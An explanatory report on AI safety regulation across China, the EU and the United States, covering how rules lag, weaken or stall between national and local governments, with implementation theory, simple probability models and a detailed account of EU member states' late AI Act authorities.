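# How AI safety rules spread, weaken or stall between national and local governments in China, the EU and the United States

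## The levels of government an AI safety rule passes through

Governments make binding rules for artificial intelligence (AI) at several levels. In China, national ministries and regulators issue most of them. The European Union (EU) adopted its AI Act in 2024 for all 27 member states. In the United States, where Congress has passed no general AI law, state legislatures make most of the binding rules.

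After a government writes an AI safety rule, officials must work out the technical details, choose and staff an office to supervise companies, and eventually punish companies that break the rule. Much of this work falls to a different government from the one that wrote the rule, such as a province, member state or city, which has its own budget and its own reasons for wanting AI companies nearby. Political scientists call the movement of a policy from one government to another diffusion. Diffusion is vertical when a policy moves up or down between levels of government, and horizontal when governments at the same level, such as US states, copy one another.

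### Mandates, plans and promises

A safety mandate is a binding public requirement meant to reduce harm from AI systems. One example is California's SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Center Forward (2026), a US policy organisation, the law requires developers of advanced AI models to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures and to report incidents, and it protects whistleblowing employees. Laws of this type apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, but each law defines that group in its own way.

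A voluntary commitment can address similar issues without legally binding anyone. On September 29, 2026, six US companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document on AI safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). They have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the legal position accurately in its title, since a company that misses the deadline breaks its promise but no law. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 also sets up federal vetting of the most advanced systems for up to a month before their release, but Newsday reported that developers may choose whether to take part.

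An industry plan like "AI Plus", a development initiative of the State Council (China's cabinet), gives officials goals to reach but puts no duty on companies, even where it mentions safety. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists it alongside China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven national bodies issued jointly in 2023 and which do bind companies offering generative AI to the public.

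The Chinese texts also pose a translation problem because Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, as the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) noted. In English, safety is mostly about accidents and faults, while security is mostly about attackers. The English version of the *AI Safety Governance Framework* from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, has "safety" in its title and "security" in its first principle.

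*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compared the terms that appear near "safety" in official policy texts of 2023–2025 from the EU, the United States and China. It scored pairs of terms by how much more often they appeared together in a 15-word window than chance would predict, with 1 meaning that they always appear together. The term most strongly associated with "safety" was "health" in the EU texts (0.52) and "robustness" in the US texts (0.38). In the Chinese texts, the term most strongly associated with *anquan* (safety or security) was "stability" (0.24).

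The American figure is weak evidence. Guo and Zhang counted "robustness" in just 15 windows, and a 15-word window that moves one word at a time passes over any single word 15 times, so the result seems to rest on one use of the word. By the same arithmetic, the Chinese texts contain "stability" about nine times, nearly always close to *anquan*. Nine is still not many, but the pairing fits the content of the rules. The Interim Measures, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises them, require security assessments, lawful training data and output consistent with "core socialist values". A Chinese rule can thus be both a safety mandate and a censorship rule. The China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, judges key parts of the official view of AI safety "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

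### From adoption to the first penalty

An AI safety rule affects companies through a series of steps, and it can stall at any of them. A legislature or ministry adopts the rule, and officials or standards bodies write the detail. Governments name and fund the authorities that will apply it. Those authorities start to supervise companies by asking for documents or testing systems, and at some point one of them imposes a penalty.

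Adoption alone can take years. A comprehensive Chinese AI law has been in the State Council's legislative plan since 2023 but has not passed, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Members of the US Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

A legislature can also undo what it has adopted. Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024. The state then postponed it twice, Elon Musk's company xAI sued, the US Justice Department intervened, and a federal court issued an injunction, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*. On May 14, 2026, weeks before the law was due to start, the governor signed a replacement. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that the 2024 act will therefore never take effect. The new law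 starts on January 1, 2027. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that it omits the old law's duty of reasonable care and annual impact assessments.

Even when a law survives, companies may not know exactly what it requires. The AI Act places strict duties on high-risk systems, which it identifies by their use, for example in hiring or in medical devices. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that carry a presumption of compliance with EU law, but the standards came late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July 2026 law that amended the AI Act, postponed the high-risk duties. It cites the delay in standards and the late creation of national authorities as reasons why compliance had proved a heavier burden than expected.

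Member states have also been slow to name their authorities. *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a research note for the European Parliament, found that the Commission's list of national contact points for the Act covered eight of the 27 member states in March 2026 (Marcelin, 2026). National authorities received their enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, but the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026) points out that enforcement can in practice begin only once a member state has set up its authority. By August 2, the Act's bans on certain AI practices had applied for eighteen months.

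An authority needs evidence to impose a penalty, and another company may hold that evidence. For example, a national office investigating a hiring tool may need information about the underlying model, which a different company trained. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 75*, a national office that has tried everything reasonable to get the information can send a reasoned request to the AI Office, a part of the Commission. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply the relevant information.

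### How the three systems divide the work

China is a unitary state, so a national rule applies in every province from its start date without a provincial vote. The main regulator of public AI services is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which the China Media Project describes as a body directly under the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department. The CAC's provincial offices take instructions from it but also depend on local governments for posts and money, and those governments usually want their AI companies to grow. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026) lists the ministries for education, public security, and industry and information technology among the bodies that issued the Interim Measures with the CAC. Most of these bodies have local bureaus, so one rule can reach a city through several offices. Chinese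 regulators also rely on campaign-style enforcement, which replaces steady supervision with short, intense, centrally ordered drives against chosen violations.

The EU's AI Act is a regulation, a type of law that binds companies in every member state directly, so national parliaments don't have to vote it into force and can't rewrite its duties. A directive, the other main type of EU law, works through laws that each member state must pass. Member states still "hold a key role" in enforcing the AI Act, according to its preamble, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 153* reproduces.

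The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 70* requires each member state to name at least two kinds of authority. The notifying authority, Marcelin explains, designates independent testing organisations, called "notified bodies", to assess high-risk systems before companies put them on the market. It does not examine AI systems itself. The market surveillance authority checks AI systems already on sale or in use. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists its powers, which include access to documentation, data sets and source code, orders for corrective measures, and penalties. Article 70 also requires these authorities to be independent and have enough money and expert staff, and member states must report on this to the Commission every two years. Each state decides how much money to provide. If a state names no market surveillance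 authority, the Commission may open an infringement procedure against it.

The Commission's AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many kinds of task and that developers can build into many systems. The 2026 amendments, in the new Article 75, extended the office's exclusive authority to AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines, and to AI systems built by the same company or corporate group as the underlying model. National authorities still oversee systems in the second category if they are connected with products under EU product law, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, or the work of police, border agencies and financial institutions.

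Two products built on one model can therefore have different supervisors. The AI Office supervises a chatbot from the company that trained the model, while a member state's authority supervises a recruitment tool that an unrelated firm has built on the same model. If a national authority suspects a breach in a system that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the Office to look into it, and the Office must say within four months whether it will act. Before the amendments passed, Marcelin reported that researchers still saw enforcement of the Act as mainly national and expected it to be uneven.

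US states can pass AI laws without federal permission. By March 2026, 44 states had at least one, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026), but there was no comprehensive federal AI law. A state law binds companies unless federal law displaces it (preemption) or a court blocks it on other grounds, such as violating the US Constitution. Congress can preempt state AI laws, but the president cannot do so simply by announcing a policy. Trump's executive order of December 2025 favoured light national rules over state ones, but the law firm Baker Botts stresses that the order does not itself invalidate any state AI law. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the November 2026 elections may have made a federal standard more likely, but she does not expect them to end the patchwork of state laws.

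### Lag, dilution, selective adoption and counter-rules

Lag is the time between a rule's adoption and either the day its duties bind or the day an authority first enforces them. These dates can differ. The AI Act's bans, for example, bound companies from February 2025, well before national authorities had powers to enforce them. The time from adoption to binding force also varies widely between rules. China's Interim Measures took effect 36 days after their issue in July 2023. The AI Act dates from June 2024, and its duties for high-risk uses such as hiring will bind almost three and a half years later, from December 2, 2027, on the revised schedule in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

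Dilution is the loss of content or strictness when another level of government rewrites, amends or interprets a rule. The law firm Goodwin (2026) observes that the US federal order on vetting advanced models adopts a standard for frontier AI safety similar to the one in state laws. The federal standard is voluntary, while the state laws are binding, though it is unclear whether the order's drafters worked from those laws. A slightly different case is a legislature softening its own law, as the EU did in 2026 when it changed a duty to "ensure" a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff into a duty to "support" its development.

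Selective adoption means taking up the parts of a higher government's policy that suit local interests and neglecting the rest. In China, provincial AI offices adapt national policy to local needs. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) reports that Guangdong's office concentrates on smart-city projects and that Zhejiang prioritizes AI in e-commerce logistics. Both choices match what the provinces already do well. These examples show only the first part of selective adoption, because Zhejiang's preference for logistics does not prove that it neglects safety.

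A counter-rule is a law or order that one level of government uses to block or contradict another level's rule, or to exempt companies from it. The December 2025 executive order was an attempted counter-rule. It could not strike down state laws, so it directed federal agencies to act against them, and in January 2026 the attorney general set up a task force to challenge them in court. Goodwin reported that, by June, the order had not yet displaced the rules emerging in the states.

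These four terms do not apply equally well everywhere. China's central government and the EU both have mandates to pass down, so a text can be followed to Guangdong or Germany to see what becomes of it. The US federal government has no general AI mandate to pass down. American rules spread mostly from state to state, and sometimes from the states to the federal level. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would make the states' approach to frontier models national, according to Goodwin, while preempting certain state laws on AI development for three years. The lags are hard to compare for the same reason. SB 53 took effect about three months after it was signed, but a single state government wrote it and enforces it, whereas the AI Act has to wait for 27 national governments.

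## Why requirements weaken between levels

Political scientists were studying lag and dilution decades before the first AI rules, and much of their theory goes back to a jobs programme in Oakland, California. In the 1960s the Economic Development Administration, a US federal agency, funded building projects there to create permanent jobs for members of minorities. *The EDA in Oakland* describes one project, a hangar and a terminal. The plan was for a private company to lease the terminal, expand and hire minority workers. The money was available, the local parties seemed willing and there was little conflict, but several years later the programme had achieved almost nothing.

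In *Implementation*, first published in 1973, Pressman and Wildavsky (1984) traced the failure to causes "of a prosaic and everyday character". The participants had to reach one agreement after another and then keep to them. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 30 points that required a decision and about 70 separate agreements.

*The Policy Implementation Process* (1975) holds that implementation begins only once a legislature has passed a law and committed the money, and quotes an earlier study's remark that "You can't finish what you haven't started." By that definition, China's comprehensive AI law has not failed at implementation, because it is still a plan, and an EU member state that has set aside no money for its AI authority has not yet begun implementation.

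### The arithmetic of 70 agreements

If each agreement succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that all n succeed is pⁿ. With 70 agreements, that is about one in six million at p = 0.8 and 49% at p = 0.99. The chance of full success falls below one half at four agreements when p = 0.8 and at 69 when p = 0.99.

Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that real agreements are linked and that people can try again. A ministry that refuses in March may accept in June. If p = 0.8 and each party gets two tries, an agreement fails only when both tries fail, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The agreement therefore succeeds 96% of the time. Over 70 agreements the retries make an enormous difference:

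| Chance that a single try succeeds | All 70 succeed, one try each | Up to two tries each | Up to three tries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 in 6 million | 6% | 57% |
| 0.90 | 0.06% | 49% | 93% |
| 0.95 | 3% | 84% | 99% |
| 0.99 | 49% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Negotiators can also bundle agreements. If the parties settle the 70 points in ten packages, and each try at a package has an 80% chance of success, the chance of settling all ten is 11% with one try per package and 92% with up to three. Negotiators can also approach the most willing parties first, so that each acceptance makes the next one likelier. If the first party has a 20% chance of refusing and every acceptance halves that chance for the next party, all of them accept about 65% of the time, however long the list is. A government can also cut the policy down so that it needs fewer agreements, which makes some action more likely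 but dilutes the policy.

*Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) checked the original model and found that its conclusion depends on its assumptions, that its probabilities have no empirical basis and that it fits only one special case of implementation. The model is therefore unsuitable for forecasting what will happen to a particular AI law. It does explain how a project can stall even when everyone involved supports it, and why the number of necessary agreements matters.

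Officials have to agree on more questions before they can enforce a vague duty than a specific one, which gives reluctant parties more chances to refuse. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish risk assessments, and officials can start checking for those once they know which companies the law covers. To enforce a duty such as the "reasonable care" in Colorado's abandoned law, officials would first have to agree on which harms count, which tests are good enough and who may judge the results.

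### Loss of content on the way down

Pressman and Wildavsky's calculation allows only full success or failure, but most AI rules end up somewhere in between. A second group of theories, about large organisations, deals with this partial loss. In a passage quoted on the economics site Econlib, the economist Gordon Tullock compared the way orders move through a bureaucracy to "whispering down the lane", the children's game in which a message changes as each player whispers it to the next.

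In 1967 another economist, Oliver Williamson, turned the idea into a formula. He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies, according to *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015), which quotes him at length. His evidence came from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass on stories and pictures in a chain. In one example, 18 people each redrew the previous person's sketch, and an owl became a recognisable cat. The participants often believed they had passed on everything important. Williamson therefore thought control would decline even if subordinates fully shared their superiors' goals.

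If each level keeps a fraction f of a rule's intent and nobody restores what is lost, the fraction left after k levels is f to the power k. For example, a national duty to test AI models for dangerous abilities before release might pass from the national regulator to a provincial office, then a city office, then an inspector, which makes three levels. Passing it on to the company's compliance staff and then to the engineers who run the tests would make five. If f is 0.9, 73% of the intent survives three levels and 59% survives five. If f is 0.8, 51% survives three levels and 33% survives five.

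These percentages give every part of a rule equal weight, but the parts are rarely equally important. If the missing part is the test result at which a company must stop a release, the remaining 59% may have very little effect.

The economist Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, put more weight on self-interest. He argued that officials interpret orders to benefit themselves, their section or a policy they care about, then pass that version down. Under many common conditions these distortions build up from level to level, until low-level officials may be doing things unrelated to the goals set at the top. Downs also expected officials to prefer simpler and narrower policies than unbiased officials would choose, and ones that pay less attention to uncertainty, especially under time pressure. AI safety duties often concern abilities that no model has yet shown, so they involve a lot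 of uncertainty. By Downs's reasoning, a provincial office with a deadline would reduce such a duty to a checklist of known faults.

Reports going up the hierarchy also lose accuracy, and Downs thought they tend to be too optimistic. If reports, like orders, lose 10% at each level, only 53% (0.9 to the power 6) remains after a rule passes down three levels and a report passes back up. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn simulated how communication deteriorates over time and concluded that every hierarchy eventually becomes uncontrollable, meaning that the top has too little information even to diagnose what is wrong. This result depends on their assumptions and doesn't predict when any real ministry would reach that point, but it suggests that a government can lose track of a safety rule without noticing.

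The whispering game is an imperfect model of government, because everyone in a government can read the original text. An inspector in Munich does not need a ministry's summary to know what the AI Act contains. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn answer that people misread formal texts too. That is true, but a published text limits how far the wording can drift. Officials' interpretation of the text and the effort they put in can still change.

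The formula also assumes that nobody recovers lost intent. Downs thought that leaders need duplicate channels of information, and ways to bypass intermediate levels, to find out how much distortion there is. If such checks recover half of what each level loses, f rises from 0.9 to 0.95 and five levels keep 77% of the intent instead of 59%. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* used a later version of Williamson's model to simulate remedies such as a second chain of command in organisations of 3 to 11 levels. In 1978 the economists Calvo and Wellisz argued that extra levels do not limit a firm's size if workers cannot tell when someone is watching them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn consider that result refuted, but it is still a reason to expect more from surprise inspections than from annual reports.

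How much of a requirement is lost at each level also depends on the kind of instruction. In a survey covering 215 departments, control over how people worked showed almost no consistency from one level to the next, while control over measurable output passed through three levels with relatively little loss. The value of f may therefore be close to 1 for a duty to file a report by a certain date, but it is probably much lower for a duty to supervise developers attentively.

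### Waiting for the slowest government

Retries take time, which the table above leaves out. At p = 0.8 an agreement takes 1.25 tries on average, so 70 agreements take about 88 tries. If each try lasts two weeks and officials work through the agreements one after another, they need almost three and a half years. If they pursue all 70 at the same time, they wait only for the slowest, which takes about seven weeks on average.

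When a rule requires many governments to act at the same time, the slowest can still take very long. Suppose that 27 governments start setting up their AI authorities on the same day, and that each takes time m on average. Suppose also that the delays are independent and exponentially distributed, so a government that hasn't finished has the same chance of finishing in the next month however long it has been working.

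While all 27 are still busy, the average wait until one of them finishes is m/27. The average wait for the next is m/26, then m/25, and so on until one government is left, which takes a further m. The sum is

m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/27) ≈ 3.9m.

If governments take six months on average, more than half will typically finish within four and a half months, but the expected wait for the last is 23 months. Adding governments lengthens that wait only a little, but halving the average delay halves it. The expected wait for the last government is 4.0 times the average delay for the 31 provincial-level governments of mainland China, and 3.2 times for 13 governments.

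Each assumption can fail. Setting up an authority has stages, so a government that has been working for a year is usually closer to finishing than one that has just begun. If each delay were instead equally likely to take any value between zero and 2m, the expected wait for the last of 27 governments would be only 1.9m. Delays also have shared causes, such as an unfinished European standard, which hold up all 27 governments together, so they finish later but closer to one another. Average delays also differ between governments. A country without a stable parliamentary majority may take many times longer than its neighbours, and if one government never acts, the wait for the last never ends.

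Some rules can work before every government enforces them. A ban that 20 countries enforce protects people in those 20, and a company that sells one product across the EU may change it everywhere after a penalty in one large market. The slowest government matters most when companies can move a risky activity to a place where nobody supervises it. The AI Act deadlines that EU member states have missed therefore matter more for some duties than for others.

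### Officials with reasons of their own

An official can understand a rule and still not carry it out. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a central government, delegates work to an agent, such as a province, that has its own aims and knows more than the principal about what it is doing. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh found in *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*, for example, that Chinese provinces put their local economies first and do not share the centre's security ambitions for AI.

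Dixit (2006) modelled a version of the problem in which only the middle-level officials know what it costs to provide a public service. Officials whose costs are low can pretend that they are high. To get a truthful answer, the ruler has to pay these officials more than the work costs them. A ruler who wants the money for other purposes will pay less and accept a poorer service. The top level of government may therefore have chosen to accept under-enforcement to save money.

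The principal-agent model fits a city that hosts several large AI developers, where local officials know far better than the national government how hard it is to test the developers' systems. If the duty to test is vague, the national government cannot easily check claims about the cost or results of testing. The model therefore predicts long reports and few real tests.

*Selective policy implementation in rural China* (O'Brien and Li, 1999) explains why Chinese local officials enforced some policies and ignored others. Officials pressed villagers to pay taxes, accept cremation and practise birth control, but ignored bans on excessive levies and on coercing villagers. Compliance with these bans was harder to measure. O'Brien and Li traced the pattern to the way each level of the state manages the officials one level below it, judging them under "responsibility systems" that reward performance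 on set tasks. The mass campaigns of earlier decades, which had put pressure on officials from outside the hierarchy, had ended.

A provincial cyberspace office can count registered chatbots and deleted posts more easily than disasters prevented by careful safety tests. If O'Brien and Li are right, the office is therefore likely to enforce a rule's countable duties strictly and neglect its vague ones, even when both are in the same article. This prediction is easier to check than a general claim that enforcement is weak, because it is more specific.

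O'Brien and Li also described how villagers used the central government's own policies and laws to protest against local officials, which they called "rightful resistance". This remedy depends on people who can see the violation. Villagers knew when an official had overcharged them, but few people outside an AI company would know that it had skipped a safety test. Its employees are the most likely to notice, which is a good reason for a safety law to protect whistleblowers.

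Officials may neglect a duty because they lack time, even when their province has no interest in neglecting it and the target is well chosen. Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) describes how teachers, police officers and welfare workers, who have considerable discretion and too little time for their cases, cope through routines and shortcuts. For the people they deal with, those routines are the policy. An examiner with three days to judge a 400-page AI risk assessment is in a similar position. Lipsky's argument suggests that she will check whether the required headings are there, but not whether the tests under them were any good, which would take a specialist with much more time.

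Richard Matland's 1995 model combines two of these themes, the clarity of a policy and the conflict over it. Hill and Hupe (2002), in *Implementing Public Policy*, a textbook on the subject, include his scheme. It has four types, here with an AI duty as an illustration of each:

| Wording | Conflict | Matland's term | What mostly decides the outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Low | Administrative | Money and staff | Naming a contact point for incident reports |
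| Clear | High | Political | Which side has more power | Fining a large local employer for each unreported incident |
| Vague | Low | Experimental | Which people happen to be involved | The EU duty to "support" AI literacy among staff |
| Vague | High | Symbolic | The strength of local coalitions | "Reasonable care" by a frontier developer |

Vague requirements are hard to monitor, and their results differ from place to place, whether or not they are seriously contested. If there is little conflict over a vague duty, local officials may give it low priority, or an enthusiastic one may improve on what its drafters intended. If the conflict is serious, opponents can exploit the vagueness. For example, after the US Supreme Court ordered schools to end racial segregation "with all deliberate speed", states used the phrase to delay integration, as *Democratic Policy Implementation in an Ambiguous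 World* (2023) recounts.

Matland's scheme implies that regions will implement the same vague AI duty differently. A region with a few small AI firms may experiment with ways to apply it, while the region where the largest developer pays its taxes may implement it only symbolically. An average across regions would hide this difference.

The accounts also imply different remedies. If requirements weaken because local officials misunderstand them, clearer wording is enough. If they weaken because of local interests, clearer wording helps only when someone from outside checks compliance, as central inspectors do. More staff would help Lipsky's examiner but would change little in a city whose officials prefer not to know about violations. A government that misjudges the cause can therefore spend years writing guidance to clarify rules that its local offices already understood.

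### Evidence that would count against these accounts

Lower levels of government sometimes make a rule stricter, which the formulas in this section cannot show because neither p nor f can be greater than 1. EU member states have often added requirements when turning directives into national law, which critics call gold-plating. The AI Act leaves less room for this because it is a regulation, but it lets member states pass stricter laws on remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition in public places. The Chinese expression *cengceng jiama* describes officials raising a target at each level on its way down. If every level added 10%, a target would be 61% higher after five levels.

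Some of the theories can also explain why officials go further than expected. Downs described officials he called zealots, who are loyal to one narrow policy and seek power to advance it. A zealot in a state attorney general's office could enforce an AI law more vigorously than the legislature expected. O'Brien and Li's account can explain why officials overshoot countable targets, because superiors who reward officials for numbers will also get inflated numbers.

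Incentive theories would have much more difficulty explaining a local government that regularly strengthened a vague safety duty against its own economic interest when no higher level of government was measuring the results. One unusually committed official could account for a single case, but a pattern across many places would mean that officials care about safety, or fear blame for an accident, more than these theories assume.

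Nobody observes f or p directly, either. A researcher who finds a weakened rule can always say afterwards that f must have been low. Oakland is also a selected case, since it became famous because it failed. A fair test has to fix its prediction in advance. To test O'Brien and Li's argument, a researcher could compare the enforcement of a countable duty and a vague one in the same law under the same authority. Equal enforcement would count against the argument. To test the control-loss formula, a researcher could compare rules that pass through two levels with similar rules that pass through five. If the shorter chain preserves no more of the content, something other than the number of levels is responsible, perhaps the topic or the money.

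O'Brien later raised a more basic objection, commenting that work by the sociologist Xueguang Zhou implies that much of the research on weak implementation in China may be misdirected. The central government announces far more than anyone could carry out, and the system may depend on local officials ignoring many of its instructions without punishment. Where that is so, neglect of a rule does not show that it weakened between levels, because the central government never expected full compliance. The published text of an AI rule cannot settle whether this applies to it. The treatment of local officials who neglect the rule is better evidence. If their superiors know about the neglect and promote them anyway, the requirement was probably already weak when the central government issued it.

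## Delay in the EU: authorities and standards that arrive late

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the last of its duties should start to apply on August 2, 2028. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, spent about three years on the text and added the chapter on general-purpose AI models. The Act came into force on August 1, 2024, but its parts start to apply on different dates. In 2026 the EU moved several of those dates.

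| Part of the Act | Date in the 2024 text | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain AI practices | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models; deadline for states to name their authorities | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Most other rules, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot; start of national enforcement | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
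| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or of children | None | December 2, 2026 |
| At least one "sandbox" (a supervised testing scheme) in each state | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2027 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The two high-risk dates moved because national authorities and technical standards were both late.

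### How many states have an authority

The number of EU member states that have named their AI authorities depends on whether one counts single points of contact or legal designations, since a state can have one without the other. The Commission publishes a list of single points of contact, the one office in each country that the public and other authorities can write to. A legal designation is a national act that appoints particular bodies as market surveillance and notifying authorities.

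The Commission expected the delay. Euronews reported in May 2025 that in at least half of the member states it was still unclear which authority would be responsible (Kroet, 2025). In late June, five weeks before the deadline, the head of the Commission's digital department asked all 27 governments to name their authorities, report on those authorities' funding and staff, and send in their rules on penalties. An annex to the letter, *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (European Commission, 2025), told governments that would miss the deadline to send the remaining steps, the expected date, and any political circumstances that might change it.

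*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reports that, a week before the deadline, 21 member states had not yet submitted an implementing law and 13 had not announced their authorities.

The European Commission's list had seven countries in 2025, according to Newswav's *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses’ AI Act compliance*, and only Italy had joined them by March 2026. In April 2026 the Commission still marked three of the eight entries (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) as awaiting a final national decision.

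The best source on legal designations is a table by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks. On June 17, 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, nine member states had designated both types of authority: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Another 12 had a bill, an announcement or one of the two authorities. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had designated no authority.

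The two counts overlap only partly. Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta had designated both authorities but were not on the Commission's list in April. Latvia, Luxembourg and Spain were on the list but had not finished designating their authorities. Reading "eight of 27" as the number of states able to enforce the Act is therefore wrong for at least seven countries.

The figure of nine is the most recent that covers every member state. Later reports deal with single countries, and one casts doubt on that figure. *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), an article in the Danish newspaper B.T., reported on August 6 that Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor and had no route for complaints. Yet a Danish law had designated three market surveillance authorities a year earlier. Both could be true if that law gave the authorities powers over only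 some of the Act's duties, such as the early bans.

*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) gives a larger number, mapping 72 bodies in 30 European countries, 41 of them market surveillance authorities. This does not show that more states have finished, because the total is of bodies, not states, and includes the offices that Austria and Belgium were only planning to use in June.

Of the 18 states that had not finished after 22 months, 12 were already partway through, so the wait for the last one should be much shorter than if states finished at random. If each state had the same chance of finishing every month, nine finished states after 22 months would imply an average delay of about four and a half years and a wait of about 18 years for the last one.

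### What held governments up

*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* gives three explanations: disputes between offices about who should do what, slow parliaments, and national politics.

In France, a dispute over the choice of authorities took months to settle, reportedly because the government found it hard to divide the powers between them. The eventual proposal was to extend the work of existing regulators, with the consumer protection directorate coordinating them, but it was still only a proposal in June 2026. Austria seems to have had the same trouble. A government package in 2023 had indicated that an AI service desk at the broadcasting and telecoms regulator would eventually become the market surveillance authority. By July 30, 2026, the government had still not introduced a bill. The Greens, in APA-OTS's *Grüne/Zorba* (2026), blamed a year of quarrels over who was responsible, though as an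 opposition party they have reason to describe the delay that way.

In Germany the main problem was politics. An early election in 2025 interrupted the work, and the draft law from before the election no longer had official standing. The new cabinet adopted a bill on February 10, 2026, six months after the deadline, and it then had to pass both chambers of parliament. Meanwhile, the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecoms and energy networks, prepared to act as the contact point. Its *Single point of contact* page listed the tasks with the caveat that the new government or parliament might decide otherwise. By July 2026 the regulator described the contact point as already existing. A contact point can answer letters without a law but needs one to investigate and fine companies.

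Starting early did not prevent delay in Luxembourg. Its government introduced a bill in December 2024, eight months before the deadline, but the bill was still a draft in June 2026.

Ireland was much faster. It used a statutory instrument, an order that a minister can sign without a new act of parliament, and gave the work to 15 existing regulators. Hungary used a government decree. Avoiding a parliamentary vote probably saved both countries time, but it can't fully explain their speed, because Denmark's law went through parliament and still took effect on the day of the deadline.

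Using existing regulators seems to matter more, because each keeps its own sector and there is less to argue about. Poland chose to create a new commission for AI, and its lower house passed the law only on June 11, 2026. Spain set up a dedicated AI agency in 2023, before the Act was final, but still had only a draft law to name its notifying authority. Ireland, however, left part of the job for later. It scheduled its national AI office, which is supposed to coordinate the 15 regulators, for August 2026, a year after it named them.

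The Act also required states to publish a list of the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection offices, by November 2, 2024. States did much better at this task, and all 27 had published a list by June 2026. They did not have to create a new institution or decide who would get new fining powers.

### Little pressure from Brussels

The Commission can open an infringement procedure against a state that has no market surveillance authority, starting with a letter of formal notice. The state has two months to answer. The Commission can then issue a reasoned opinion and finally take the state to the EU's Court of Justice. It appears not to have opened a case over a missing AI authority by early December 2026.

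The deforestation regulation, which bans selling goods linked to forest loss in the EU, suggests how long a case can take to begin. Member states had to name their authorities for it by December 30, 2023. The Commission sent letters to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland almost 35 months later, in November 2026, according to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026). At that pace, letters about AI authorities would go out in June 2028, weeks before the last of the AI Act's duties start. The comparison is probably a little unfair, because the EU has postponed the deforestation rules too, so the Commission had less reason to hurry.

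The Commission can move faster. In September 2026 it sent letters to most member states for missing recent deadlines to write directives into national law, including 18 over a single set of electricity market rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). Checking compliance with the AI rules is similar, since a government either has notified the Commission or has not. The Commission has probably held back on AI because it was late itself. It would be awkward to sue a government for missing a deadline while asking Parliament to postpone the duties that the government was supposed to enforce.

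### Duties without a supervisor

Because the Act binds companies directly, its duties apply even where a state has no market surveillance authority. Since August 2, 2026, chatbots in Austria have had to make clear that they are machines, and people who publish deepfakes have had to label them. Anyone who notices a violation can normally complain to a country's authority. Without one, Austrians have no office to complain to under the Act, and no Austrian body has the Act's powers to demand documents or order a correction.

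A state could also name an authority and still have no penalties for it to impose. The Act requires each state to set its own rules on penalties, within common limits, and the 2026 amendments confirm that these may include warnings and other measures besides fines. As Kroet explained, a state therefore needs a national law to set penalties and empower its authorities.

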